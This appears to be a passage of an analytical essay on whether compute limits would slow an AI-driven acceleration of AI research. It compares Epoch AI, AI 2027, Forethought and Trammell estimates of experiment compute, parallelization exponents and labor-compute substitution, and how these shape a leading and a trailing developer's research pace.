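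Erdil and Barnett also point out that developers have already automated much of the programming in research, first with specialised software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without a dramatic acceleration. In other parts of the economy, inputs to production are often hard to substitute for one another. If AI research resembled US manufacturing in this respect, an acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the main reason to doubt this argument, which is that extra labor could replace some experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully. Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low-quality and do not rule out an acceleration, but they consider it unlikely.

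This view is compatible with AI having large effects. Erdil later left Epoch to co-found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, with Tamay Besiroglu. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the two dismissed an intelligence explosion but expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. On this view, AI can speed up the supply of chips only after companies have deployed it throughout the semiconductor industry and among its suppliers.

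Researchers cannot simply run smaller experiments, because small ones can mislead. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Conversely, training a model on people's ratings of its answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important for GPT-4.

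Ho adds that some software progress may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same performance in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold. If so, much of the apparently steady progress comes from a few old discoveries that become more valuable as training runs grow, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains.

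The extrapolation extends to runs 100,000 times larger than the largest in the experiments. Ho also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily. A developer that could keep improving its data would not need ever larger runs. He expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but gives about a 15% chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year of AI automating research.

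Josephson's guest essay for Epoch, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that researchers first developed the three largest of them at tiny scale. Both claims could be partly right if finding an idea takes little compute and confirming that it works at scale takes a lot. A developer that has to confirm ideas itself would then need far more chips than one that can wait for a rival to do it.

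### How OpenAI divided its chips in 2024

If experiments limit progress, a leading developer should spend heavily on them. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). Press reports based on documents OpenAI had shown investors listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the spending over several years. Josh You assumed it covered two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent about $2 billion on research in 2024. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows where it draws the line between training and research, he combined them into $5 billion of research and development.

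He then estimated what OpenAI had spent on the final training runs of the models it released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which he thinks was trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Together the final runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the total for research and development.

The table compares this with Dean's breakdown for AI 2027, with Epoch's dollar figures converted into shares of OpenAI's whole compute budget.

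| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 7% (final runs of released models only) |
| Research experiments | 4% | Part of the 66% below |
| Generating training data and running AI researchers | 21% | Part of the 66% below |
| All research and development except training runs | 25% | 66% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 26% |
| Monitoring | 2% | Not estimated |

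Epoch and Dean agree fairly well about how much compute went to serving customers but disagree about the rest, partly because of definitions. Epoch's 66% includes trial runs in preparation for a final run, synthetic data, and models that OpenAI never released, and Dean may have counted some of these as training. But subtracting the 21% that Dean gives to synthetic data and AI researchers still leaves 45% for experiments and unreleased models, 11 times his 4%.

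Dean's own account also suggests that 40% is too high. He describes a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and a further stage of training on the same number for two and a half months. Together they would use about 22% of that year's compute from the 250,000 H100s that he thinks OpenAI had on average.

Epoch's estimate has weaknesses too. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The estimate also measures spending, not computation. Experiments often leave chips idle between runs, so they make up a smaller share of computation than of spending. Neither problem seems large enough to bring the experiments' share down to 4%.

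Two later findings support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gave OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2025 as $9 billion, although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange.

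For AI 2027, this means a leader has less room to speed up research by moving chips into experiments. Dean forecasts that the leader's experiment compute will grow about 500-fold by late 2027. About 60-fold comes from more chips, and the rest from raising the share used for experiments from 4% to 35%. If experiments already take more than a third of the chips, only the 60-fold growth remains. With the exponent of 0.4 that AI 2027 derived from its poll, research speed would then be a little less than half of what it would be with 500-fold growth. If speed were proportional to experiment compute, it would be about an eighth.

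### An equation without researchers

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the compute-limited view into an equation. Whitfill is at MIT, Becker works at METR and Snodin is independent. If A is the efficiency of a developer's algorithms and E is its experiment compute, then

rate of change of A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ gives the returns to more experiment compute, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. The AI Futures Model has the same structure, but in place of E^λ it uses research taste multiplied by a mixture of coding labor and experiments.

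Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More chips raise the top of this fraction, while past progress raises the bottom. When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate settles where the two effects balance:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

On this view, if a developer's compute grows half as fast, its algorithms eventually improve half as fast too. If its compute stops growing, algorithmic progress slows towards zero.

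Whitfill and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizon, which they assume depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by A. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at nearly the same rate. Since both grew steadily, they infer that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, so its growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

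OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Under the model, AI would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, four years later than if the compute trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

The team tested one part of the argument with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The authors do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line levels off slightly at the top. The test also covers only how training compute affects capability. The authors assumed that experiments alone determine algorithmic progress because this was plausible and simplified the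 mathematics. They state that this assumption rules out a software-only acceleration from the start, so their forecast is not evidence against one.

More recent figures don't fit strict proportionality well. Filan and Lifland quoted time horizons of 14 hours in 2026 and roughly two hours a year earlier, which imply a doubling about every four months. OpenAI's research and development spending grew 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. Allowing for chips that deliver about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, its compute grew about 2.5-fold. A seven-month doubling time implies 3.3-fold growth a year, so the equation would predict a doubling time longer than seven months, not shorter. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a recollection, the other is a projection, and the best AI system may not have been OpenAI's.

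An appendix to the paper adds human researchers, giving labor a weight of two thirds and compute one third. Halving compute growth then slows time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This estimate assumes that staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, so it does not cover the case where AI supplies the labor.

One can extend the appendix to that case by assuming that automated research labor grows in proportion to software efficiency. The strength of the feedback is then the labor weight times λ/β, or 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64. This is below 1, so progress on fixed chips would still slow down. The conclusion depends on the 0.95, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of λ/β for OpenAI. They explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that they consider the data behind such estimates weak. If λ/β were 1.5 or more, the feedback would sustain itself.

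### GATE models one world economy

Epoch AI's model of automation, *GATE* (2025), simulates how spending on AI affects the world economy. More spending buys chips and better software, which let AI take over more human work, and the extra output funds more investment. Its software equation has the same form as the compute-only one, but the input is total spending on software research in dollars. Epoch chose this input to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately, and suggests that users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck lower the model's returns to spending.

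GATE cannot show whether experiments or researchers limit progress, because it treats a dollar spent on either the same way. It does include reasons why chip supplies cannot grow quickly. The cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. Roughly 30% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

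In GATE, a single planner makes all the decisions to maximise the world's long-run consumption. The model has no competing companies or countries, which its developers list as a significant limitation. It also does not calculate a progress multiplier. Running it twice with different amounts of compute would simulate two separate world economies, not a leader and a follower in the same one.

### What a compute limit means for rivals

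The compute-only equation also describes one developer, but one can solve it separately for each of two rivals. Since it doesn't include AI labor, the progress multiplier is 1 for both, however good their AI is. Erdil and Barnett's less strict version would allow a higher multiplier for a while. In either case, better AI researchers give the leader little advantage.

If the two developers have equally good software, their paces differ only because of E^λ. When the compute exponent λ is 1, the ratio of their paces equals the ratio of their experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not estimate λ separately, so the table also uses λ = 0.65, the AI Futures Model's value for returns to experiment compute.

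| Leader's experiment compute ÷ follower's | Follower's pace, λ = 1 | Follower's pace, λ = 0.65 | Leader's eventual software advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 64% | 1.9 times |
| 2.7 | 37% | 52% | 2.6 times |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 4.6 times |

If both developers' compute keeps growing at the same rate, the follower's software eventually improves at the same percentage rate as the leader's, because the follower has easier ideas left to find as it falls behind. It then reaches each level of software after a fixed delay, equal to the time the leader's compute takes to grow by the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. If the follower has half the leader's chips and compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects, the delay would be about seven months.

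With a 2:1 compute gap and λ = 1, the follower initially moves at half the leader's pace, as DeepCent does in AI 2027. With a multiplier of 1, a seven-month lead equals seven months of ordinary algorithmic progress, whereas OpenBrain's two-month lead in August 2027 equals 20 to 50 months of it.

Trailing developers are much closer to the leaders than the equation suggests. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development in 2024, 23 times what Z.ai spent over a comparable period and 35 times what MiniMax spent. By the same calculation, Z.ai and MiniMax should be two and a half to three years behind, yet the AI Futures Project puts Chinese developers about seven months behind the American frontier. Some other Chinese developers have more chips than these two, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

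Denain and Wu's explanation is that companies behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumours which ideas work, train on the output of leading models, or find out that something is possible. They can then skip much of the exploration that uses most of a leader's research compute. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly fit it, and three companies are too few to confirm it. Experiment compute may still limit progress at the frontier, but it limits a follower much less when the leader has already run the experiments.

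## How much more research extra AI copies produce

In the compute-only equation, AI researchers add nothing to progress. In every other forecast they add something, so the forecast needs an estimate of how much more research a developer gets by running more copies. The estimate matters for followers because a developer with half the leader's chips can run only about half as many AI researchers.

Forecasters usually express the estimate as a parallelization exponent, p:

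research output = constant × (number of researchers)^p

If p is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If p is 0.5, they produce 1.41 times as much, and doubling the output takes four times as many researchers. If p is 0.3, doubling the output takes ten times as many.

The idea comes from growth economists, who call the loss "stepping on toes". Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. The equation has the same form as the compute-only one, but E can be any kind of research effort. When E is the number of researchers, λ is the parallelization exponent, and β still sets how quickly ideas become harder to find.

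### Why twice the researchers do less than twice the research

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a lab that doubles its researchers may only find the same algorithm twice, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can split the work into different tasks and combine the results.

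Some research steps also have to happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must identify, make and test improvements before starting another round. AI training runs are sequential too, since each step uses the result of the previous one. Extra chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or similar technical advances shorten a single run. A developer cannot avoid this sequence by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test.

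Copies of one AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI 2027 lowers its multipliers to account for this, but OpenBrain and DeepCent would both have the problem, so the adjustment mostly cancels out of the ratio of their research speeds.

### The values behind the forecasts

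Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many workers make research three times as fast. This implies a parallelization exponent of ln 3 ÷ ln 30, or 0.32, though they don't state one. Their range for the speedup, 1.5 to 6 times, gives exponents of 0.12 to 0.53.

In this estimate, making researchers faster speeds up research more than increasing their number by the same factor. Making each researcher 30 times as fast makes research 7 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.57. Faster researchers finish a sequence of steps sooner and need no extra coordination. The 0.57 is not independent evidence, though, because the compute exponent determines what it should be. If researchers and chips both ran 30 times as fast, all research would go 30 times as fast, so the exponents for speed and compute must add up to 1. The estimate uses a compute exponent of 0.4, so the speed exponent should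 be 0.6. It is lower only because of the small arithmetic error behind the factor of 7.

A developer can run fewer, faster copies on the same chips. In Dean's example, 1,000 chips could run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 copies that are 30 times as fast. At these exponents, running 440 times fewer copies cuts research by a factor of 7.1, while the extra speed raises it by a factor of 7, so the two arrangements produce about the same amount of research. If the penalty for parallel work were larger, the fast copies would produce more.

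Other forecasts apply an exponent to different things, so their values are not directly comparable:

| Forecast | What the exponent covers | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 simulation | Research effort | 0.7 | Davidson's choice of setting |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Number of AI researchers | 0.32 | Implied by a factor of 3 that they brainstormed |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Speed of AI researchers | 0.57 | Implied by a factor of 7 from their adjusted poll |
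| Davidson and Houlden | Number times speed | 0.31 | Implied by their middle estimate of the initial speedup |
| AI Futures Model | Coding labor | 0.5 | Default setting |
| GATE | Dollars spent on software research | No separate value for copies | |

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson described his parameter as a penalty on concurrent research efforts. A commenter on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* thought the mathematics covered more than that description suggests. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a forum post, reran the simulation with an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.7. This moved the forecast date of full automation about five years past 2040 with Davidson's best-guess settings, and two years later with aggressive settings.

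If extra copies and extra speed count equally, Forethought's estimate implies an exponent on labor close to AI 2027's. Davidson and Houlden, of Forethought, consider 30 copies of each researcher, each running 30 times as fast. These copies do 900 times the labor and initially make software progress about eight times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.31. AI 2027's 21-fold gain from the same labor implies 0.45. But if the speed alone made progress 7 times as fast, as in AI 2027, the extra copies would add almost nothing to Davidson and Houlden's estimate.

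Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a lower rough estimate. Eth and Davidson guess that software's doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two months, which would make progress three to six times faster. If research labor had grown 1,000-fold by then, the exponent would be 0.16 to 0.26. However, their illustrative model of AI systems writing papers assumes that output rises in proportion to the number of systems, which is an exponent of 1, and they note that their growth curves ignore "stepping on toes", the duplication of effort among researchers working in parallel.

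In the AI Futures Model, the exponent applies only to coding, and extra copies do not improve research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 3, by contrast, includes the benefit of more copies designing experiments and interpreting results.

### Why past progress does not settle the exponent

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, their growth rates determine the ratio λ/β, which corresponds to Forethought's r, but not λ itself. For computer vision, Epoch AI used the number of researchers as the measure of effort and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. An r of 1.4 fits λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 as well as it fits λ = 0.35 and β = 0.25.

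Both pairs are consistent with the same past progress, but they imply very different speedups from adding AI copies. If the research workforce suddenly grew 1,000-fold, progress would be 126 times as fast under the first pair and 11 times as fast under the second. A follower with equally good software and half as many researchers as the leader would progress at 62% of the leader's pace under the first pair and 78% under the second.

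Forecasters have therefore relied partly on intuition about what each value would mean. In one online exchange, a forecaster preferred a median of 0.4 and mentioned possible evidence for values as low as 0.2. Another objected that 1,000 researchers would then be only as productive as one researcher working 16 times as fast at 0.4, or four times as fast at 0.2. He accepted that 0.4 was plausible for the step from 100 to 1,000 researchers, which would raise output 2.5-fold, although he preferred about 0.55. The two then suspected that they had been discussing different quantities, because one of them may have been including the effect of scarce chips.

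That ambiguity affects any estimate of a follower's pace. If the exponent already includes experiment compute, the forecast applies it once to the whole research budget, but if it covers only labor, the forecast has to combine it with a separate exponent for experiments.

### What fewer copies cost a follower

AI 2027's exponents give a simple formula for two developers with equally good AI:

follower's pace ÷ leader's pace = (ratio of copies)^0.32 × (ratio of experiment compute)^0.4

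This calculation is a reconstruction from the numbers in the takeoff supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not derive DeepCent's pace this way. The calculation gives a follower with half the leader's resources 61% of the leader's pace, the same figure already calculated for DeepCent, compared with 50% in the scenario. The table varies the exponent for copies and keeps the exponent for experiments at 0.4.

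| Exponent for copies | Basis | Pace with 1/2 of the leader's compute | With 1/2.7 | With 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Implied by Dean's division of chips | 72% | 63% | 47% |
| 0.12 | Bottom of AI 2027's range | 70% | 60% | 43% |
| 0.32 | AI 2027's central estimate | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| 0.53 | Top of AI 2027's range | 53% | 40% | 22% |
| 0.6 | Needed for half the pace with half the compute | 50% | 37% | 20% |

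Matching the scenario exactly at a 2:1 compute gap requires an exponent of 0.6, which is above the range given for it. At that value the two exponents add up to 1, so research pace is proportional to compute, as in AI 2027's treaty appendix.

The central exponents sum to 0.72, almost the same as Davidson's 0.7. If his exponent covers researchers and experiments together, a follower with half the leader's researchers and experiment compute runs at 62% of the leader's pace. Adding 0.4 to his exponent would then count the shortage of experiment compute twice. It would also imply that a lab with twice the researchers and chips makes more than twice the progress, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons for applying a penalty. The AI Futures Model gives 64–71% for the same case if the follower's AI is as capable as the leader's.

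The lowest row of exponents comes from a test of whether AI 2027's numbers are consistent with each other. If output is the number of copies to the power p times experiment compute to the power 0.4, a developer does best by dividing its research compute between copies and experiments in the ratio p to 0.4. In late 2027, the leading developer in Dean's forecast uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments, which would be the best division only if p were about 0.07. If p were 0.32, the leader should use 80% as much compute for copies as for experiments, which would make its research about 20% faster.

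Dean's stated reason for stopping at 6% is that the company already has plenty of research labor. This makes sense if the exponent falls as the workforce grows. The first 30-fold increase in workers could then triple research output even though the last doubling added very little. A follower with half the copies would lose only what that last doubling adds, so the average exponent of 0.32 may overstate its loss.

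### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell thinks a constant exponent is wrong for a similar reason. With any fixed exponent above zero, a developer could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. With an exponent of 0.32, a million times as many researchers would make research about 87 times as fast, and a billion times as many about 800 times. He argues that research speed has a ceiling at any given moment, set by what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let a developer divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. Research speed then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

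The ceiling can rise, because improving the tools is itself a research problem. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models still hold.
- If they improve faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates explosively, only later.
- If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

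His model does not include competing developers, but it implies that if both the leader and the follower had more copies than they could use, the follower would lose nothing by having half as many. With equally good tools, only the shortage of experiment compute would slow the follower, and it would run at 76% of the leader's pace instead of 61%. If the leader had better tools for coordinating agents, it would gain an advantage from software, not directly from its chips.

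### From human teams to AI copies

The main argument for a milder penalty on AI is that some of the losses in human research don't come from parallel work. When spending on a field rises, salaries rise too, so each extra dollar buys less research. The average researcher also gets worse as a field expands beyond the people best suited to it. Estimates of λ that measure effort in dollars or headcount would include these effects. The effects would not apply to AI copies, which cost about the same to run and are equally good however many there are. GATE's exponent on spending is especially prone to this problem because its input is money.

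AI copies should also be easier to coordinate. New copies can start with the same weights and context as the rest and share code and experiment logs without years of training. They are unlikely to leave and found a competitor, as some human researchers do. Trammell expects the move from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together usefully. If extra copies added little, developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed, as long as their chips allowed it.

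Copies of today's AI systems think much more alike than people do, so a thousand groups of them might keep rediscovering the same few ideas. Trammell calls this a severe limitation, but he thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

Another reason for caution is that AI workforces may be far larger than any human team. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years. The first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, so ten million copies might do the work of only a few thousand people. An exponent estimated from human teams might hold at that scale, but applying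 it to millions of copies that were each as productive as an expert would be a large extrapolation.

The AI Futures Model uses the same penalty for working in parallel for both people and AI, though its developers agree that the two should ideally have separate penalties. Trammell proposes an experiment that could help to measure the difference. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and record how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Keeping the time fixed would help to separate the penalty from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is not possible with historical data. For a follower, the most important result would be how much progress the largest group makes compared with a group half its size.

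## Whether research labor can replace experiment compute

Trammell's ceiling on research speed comes from the difficulty of dividing work among many researchers. A shortage of chips could impose a separate ceiling, because even researchers who coordinate perfectly have to wait for experiments to finish. The height of this second ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labor can replace experiment compute.

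Most models assume a value for the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses 1 for scientists and compute, and the AI Futures Model uses 0.87. GATE measures research in dollars, so it needs no such value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could hold back progress, but leaves the issue to future work.

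### The formula and its ceiling

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that keeps the elasticity constant:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, which determines how fast software improves. K is experiment compute, and L is research labor from both people and AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity, σ:

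σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of K × α^(1/ρ), which rises only if the developer gets more experiment compute. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, L^ρ keeps growing, and there is no ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), which also has no ceiling, but with equal weights a developer needs 100 times the labor to do research ten times as fast.

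Suppose that α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5, which makes σ two thirds. If K and L are both 1 for the leader before it uses AI, its pace without AI is also 1. No amount of AI labor can raise that pace above 4. Each tenfold increase in labor adds less than the one before, so ten times the labor gives a pace of 2.3, 100 times gives 3.3, and 1,000 times gives 3.8.

A follower with the same human staff but half the experiment compute has a pace of 0.69 without AI and a ceiling of 2, half the leader's. Its multiplier therefore cannot exceed 2/0.69, or 2.9, compared with 4 for the leader. The follower's maximum multiplier is only about a quarter lower than the leader's, but its maximum pace is half as fast, so comparing only the multipliers understates the leader's advantage.

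The researchers who use this formula apply it to a single developer. The table below shows the results of applying it separately to a leader and a follower. Each has 1,000 times its human research labor, and the follower again has half the leader's experiment compute.

| Elasticity (exponent ρ) | Leader's pace and multiplier | Follower's pace without AI | Follower's pace with AI | Follower's multiplier | Follower's pace ÷ leader's |
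|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (−0.5) | 3.8 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 51% |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 10 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 57% |
| 1 (0) | 32 | 0.71 | 22 | 32 | 71% |
| 2 (0.5) | 270 | 0.73 | 260 | 360 | 98% |

In the bottom row, the follower has a higher multiplier than the leader. It was more limited by a lack of experiments to begin with, so it gains more from AI labor that can replace them.

The table assumes that the follower can run as many AI researchers as the leader, but with half the chips it would normally run half as many. Halving both K and L halves F at any elasticity, so once AI does nearly all the research, the follower would move at half the leader's pace in every row, before any penalty for working in parallel. The elasticity therefore affects how fast both developers go much more than it affects the ratio between their speeds. It affects the ratio mainly when the follower can keep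 up its research labor with fewer chips, for example by serving fewer customers.

### The feedback loop on fixed chips

The elasticity also helps determine whether better software can keep speeding up its own improvement. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derived the conditions for this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They assume an AI can fully replace human researchers, so research labor grows with software efficiency while experiment compute stays the same.

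With an elasticity above 1, the condition for explosive progress is that r, the returns to software research, exceeds 1. At exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight must exceed 1. Below 1, extra labor eventually adds nothing, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

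Even the middle case lowers r substantially. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of a leading developer's research spending goes on compute. If markets are competitive, that share is also compute's weight in the formula, which leaves one third for labor. They would therefore divide their estimates of r by three. This would lower their central estimates for three fields of AI from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6, all below the threshold. Forethought's range for r already includes a deduction for compute, so dividing its middle value of 1.2 by three would deduct for compute twice.

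The same weights would lower the ceiling in the worked example. With two thirds of the weight on compute and ρ still at −0.5, unlimited labor would make the leader only 2.25 times as fast.

These conditions leave out the fact that more efficient algorithms also let a developer run more experiments on the same chips, so K can grow along with L. If the two grew together, even an elasticity far below 1 would not stop an acceleration. However, if useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the developer's largest training run, and the developer uses each efficiency gain to train a better model with the same compute, the number of experiments stays the same. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth.

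### Estimates from developers' budgets

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labor with compute should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, and one that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change its mix. If companies minimise their costs, the formula implies

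ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If researchers' wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use six times as much compute per researcher at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, but only 1.4 times as much at 0.5.

The data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements give total pay for some years. Whitfill and Wu filled the other gaps with data from job advertisements and salary websites. They based compute prices on the rental rates of the chips each company probably used, and assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

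In one version of the estimate, K is research compute. In the other, K is research compute divided by the compute that the company uses for training, which gives the number of experiments it could run at the scale of its largest models. Training runs have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computation has become cheaper.

| Data used | σ when K is research compute | σ when K is frontier-sized experiments |
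|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The left column suggests that research labor can replace compute fairly easily, while the right column suggests that it cannot. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but most of the negative estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

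The weakest input is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu estimated from a single press report. The report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This would bias the slope if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it was constant at some other value. The assumption is a bigger problem for the right column, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same value in every observation. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, so the estimate depends largely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong.

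Whitfill and Wu describe the estimate of 0.89 as qualitatively similar to the others in its column, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on research speed. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the pace without AI, and the statistical uncertainty is wide enough to include an elasticity of 1. So even with research compute as the input, the case for easy substitution depends on how one measures prices.

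A more basic problem is that the estimates describe companies that hired ordinary numbers of people. None of these companies increased research labor 1,000-fold while compute stayed the same, and none had researchers who thought faster than people do. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Before these estimates existed, Erdil and Barnett had used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, taken from US manufacturing. With equal weights on labor and compute, that would cap software progress at about six times its pace without AI. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. He had been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps from about 2 to 100 times the pace without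 AI.

Some of his arguments are reasons to trust those estimates less. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In the AI 2027 survey, better researchers alone were worth a factor of six. But these differences between the data and automated research widen the uncertainty in both directions, so they don't by themselves raise the ceiling.

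There are also reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher than those over a year or so, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies need time to invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Davidson adds that a developer has several ways to improve AI and will choose whichever needs the fewest chips. It could learn from smaller experiments, design them better, or build better software around an existing model. Compute therefore puts a ceiling on progress only if every such route needs more of it.

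He also checks the ceilings against his intuition. He finds it implausible that software progress would speed up less than tenfold if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a company tomorrow, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3. He is less sure about ruling out ceilings below 30. These judgments come partly from conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labor, so they are a different kind of evidence from the economists' estimates, and not obviously better.

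The hardest objection for Davidson is that progress may need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. He answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect are consistent with that decline, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Evidence from individual companies supports him less, because the leaders have taken a growing share of the world's chips, and OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was still about ten times what its final training runs used.

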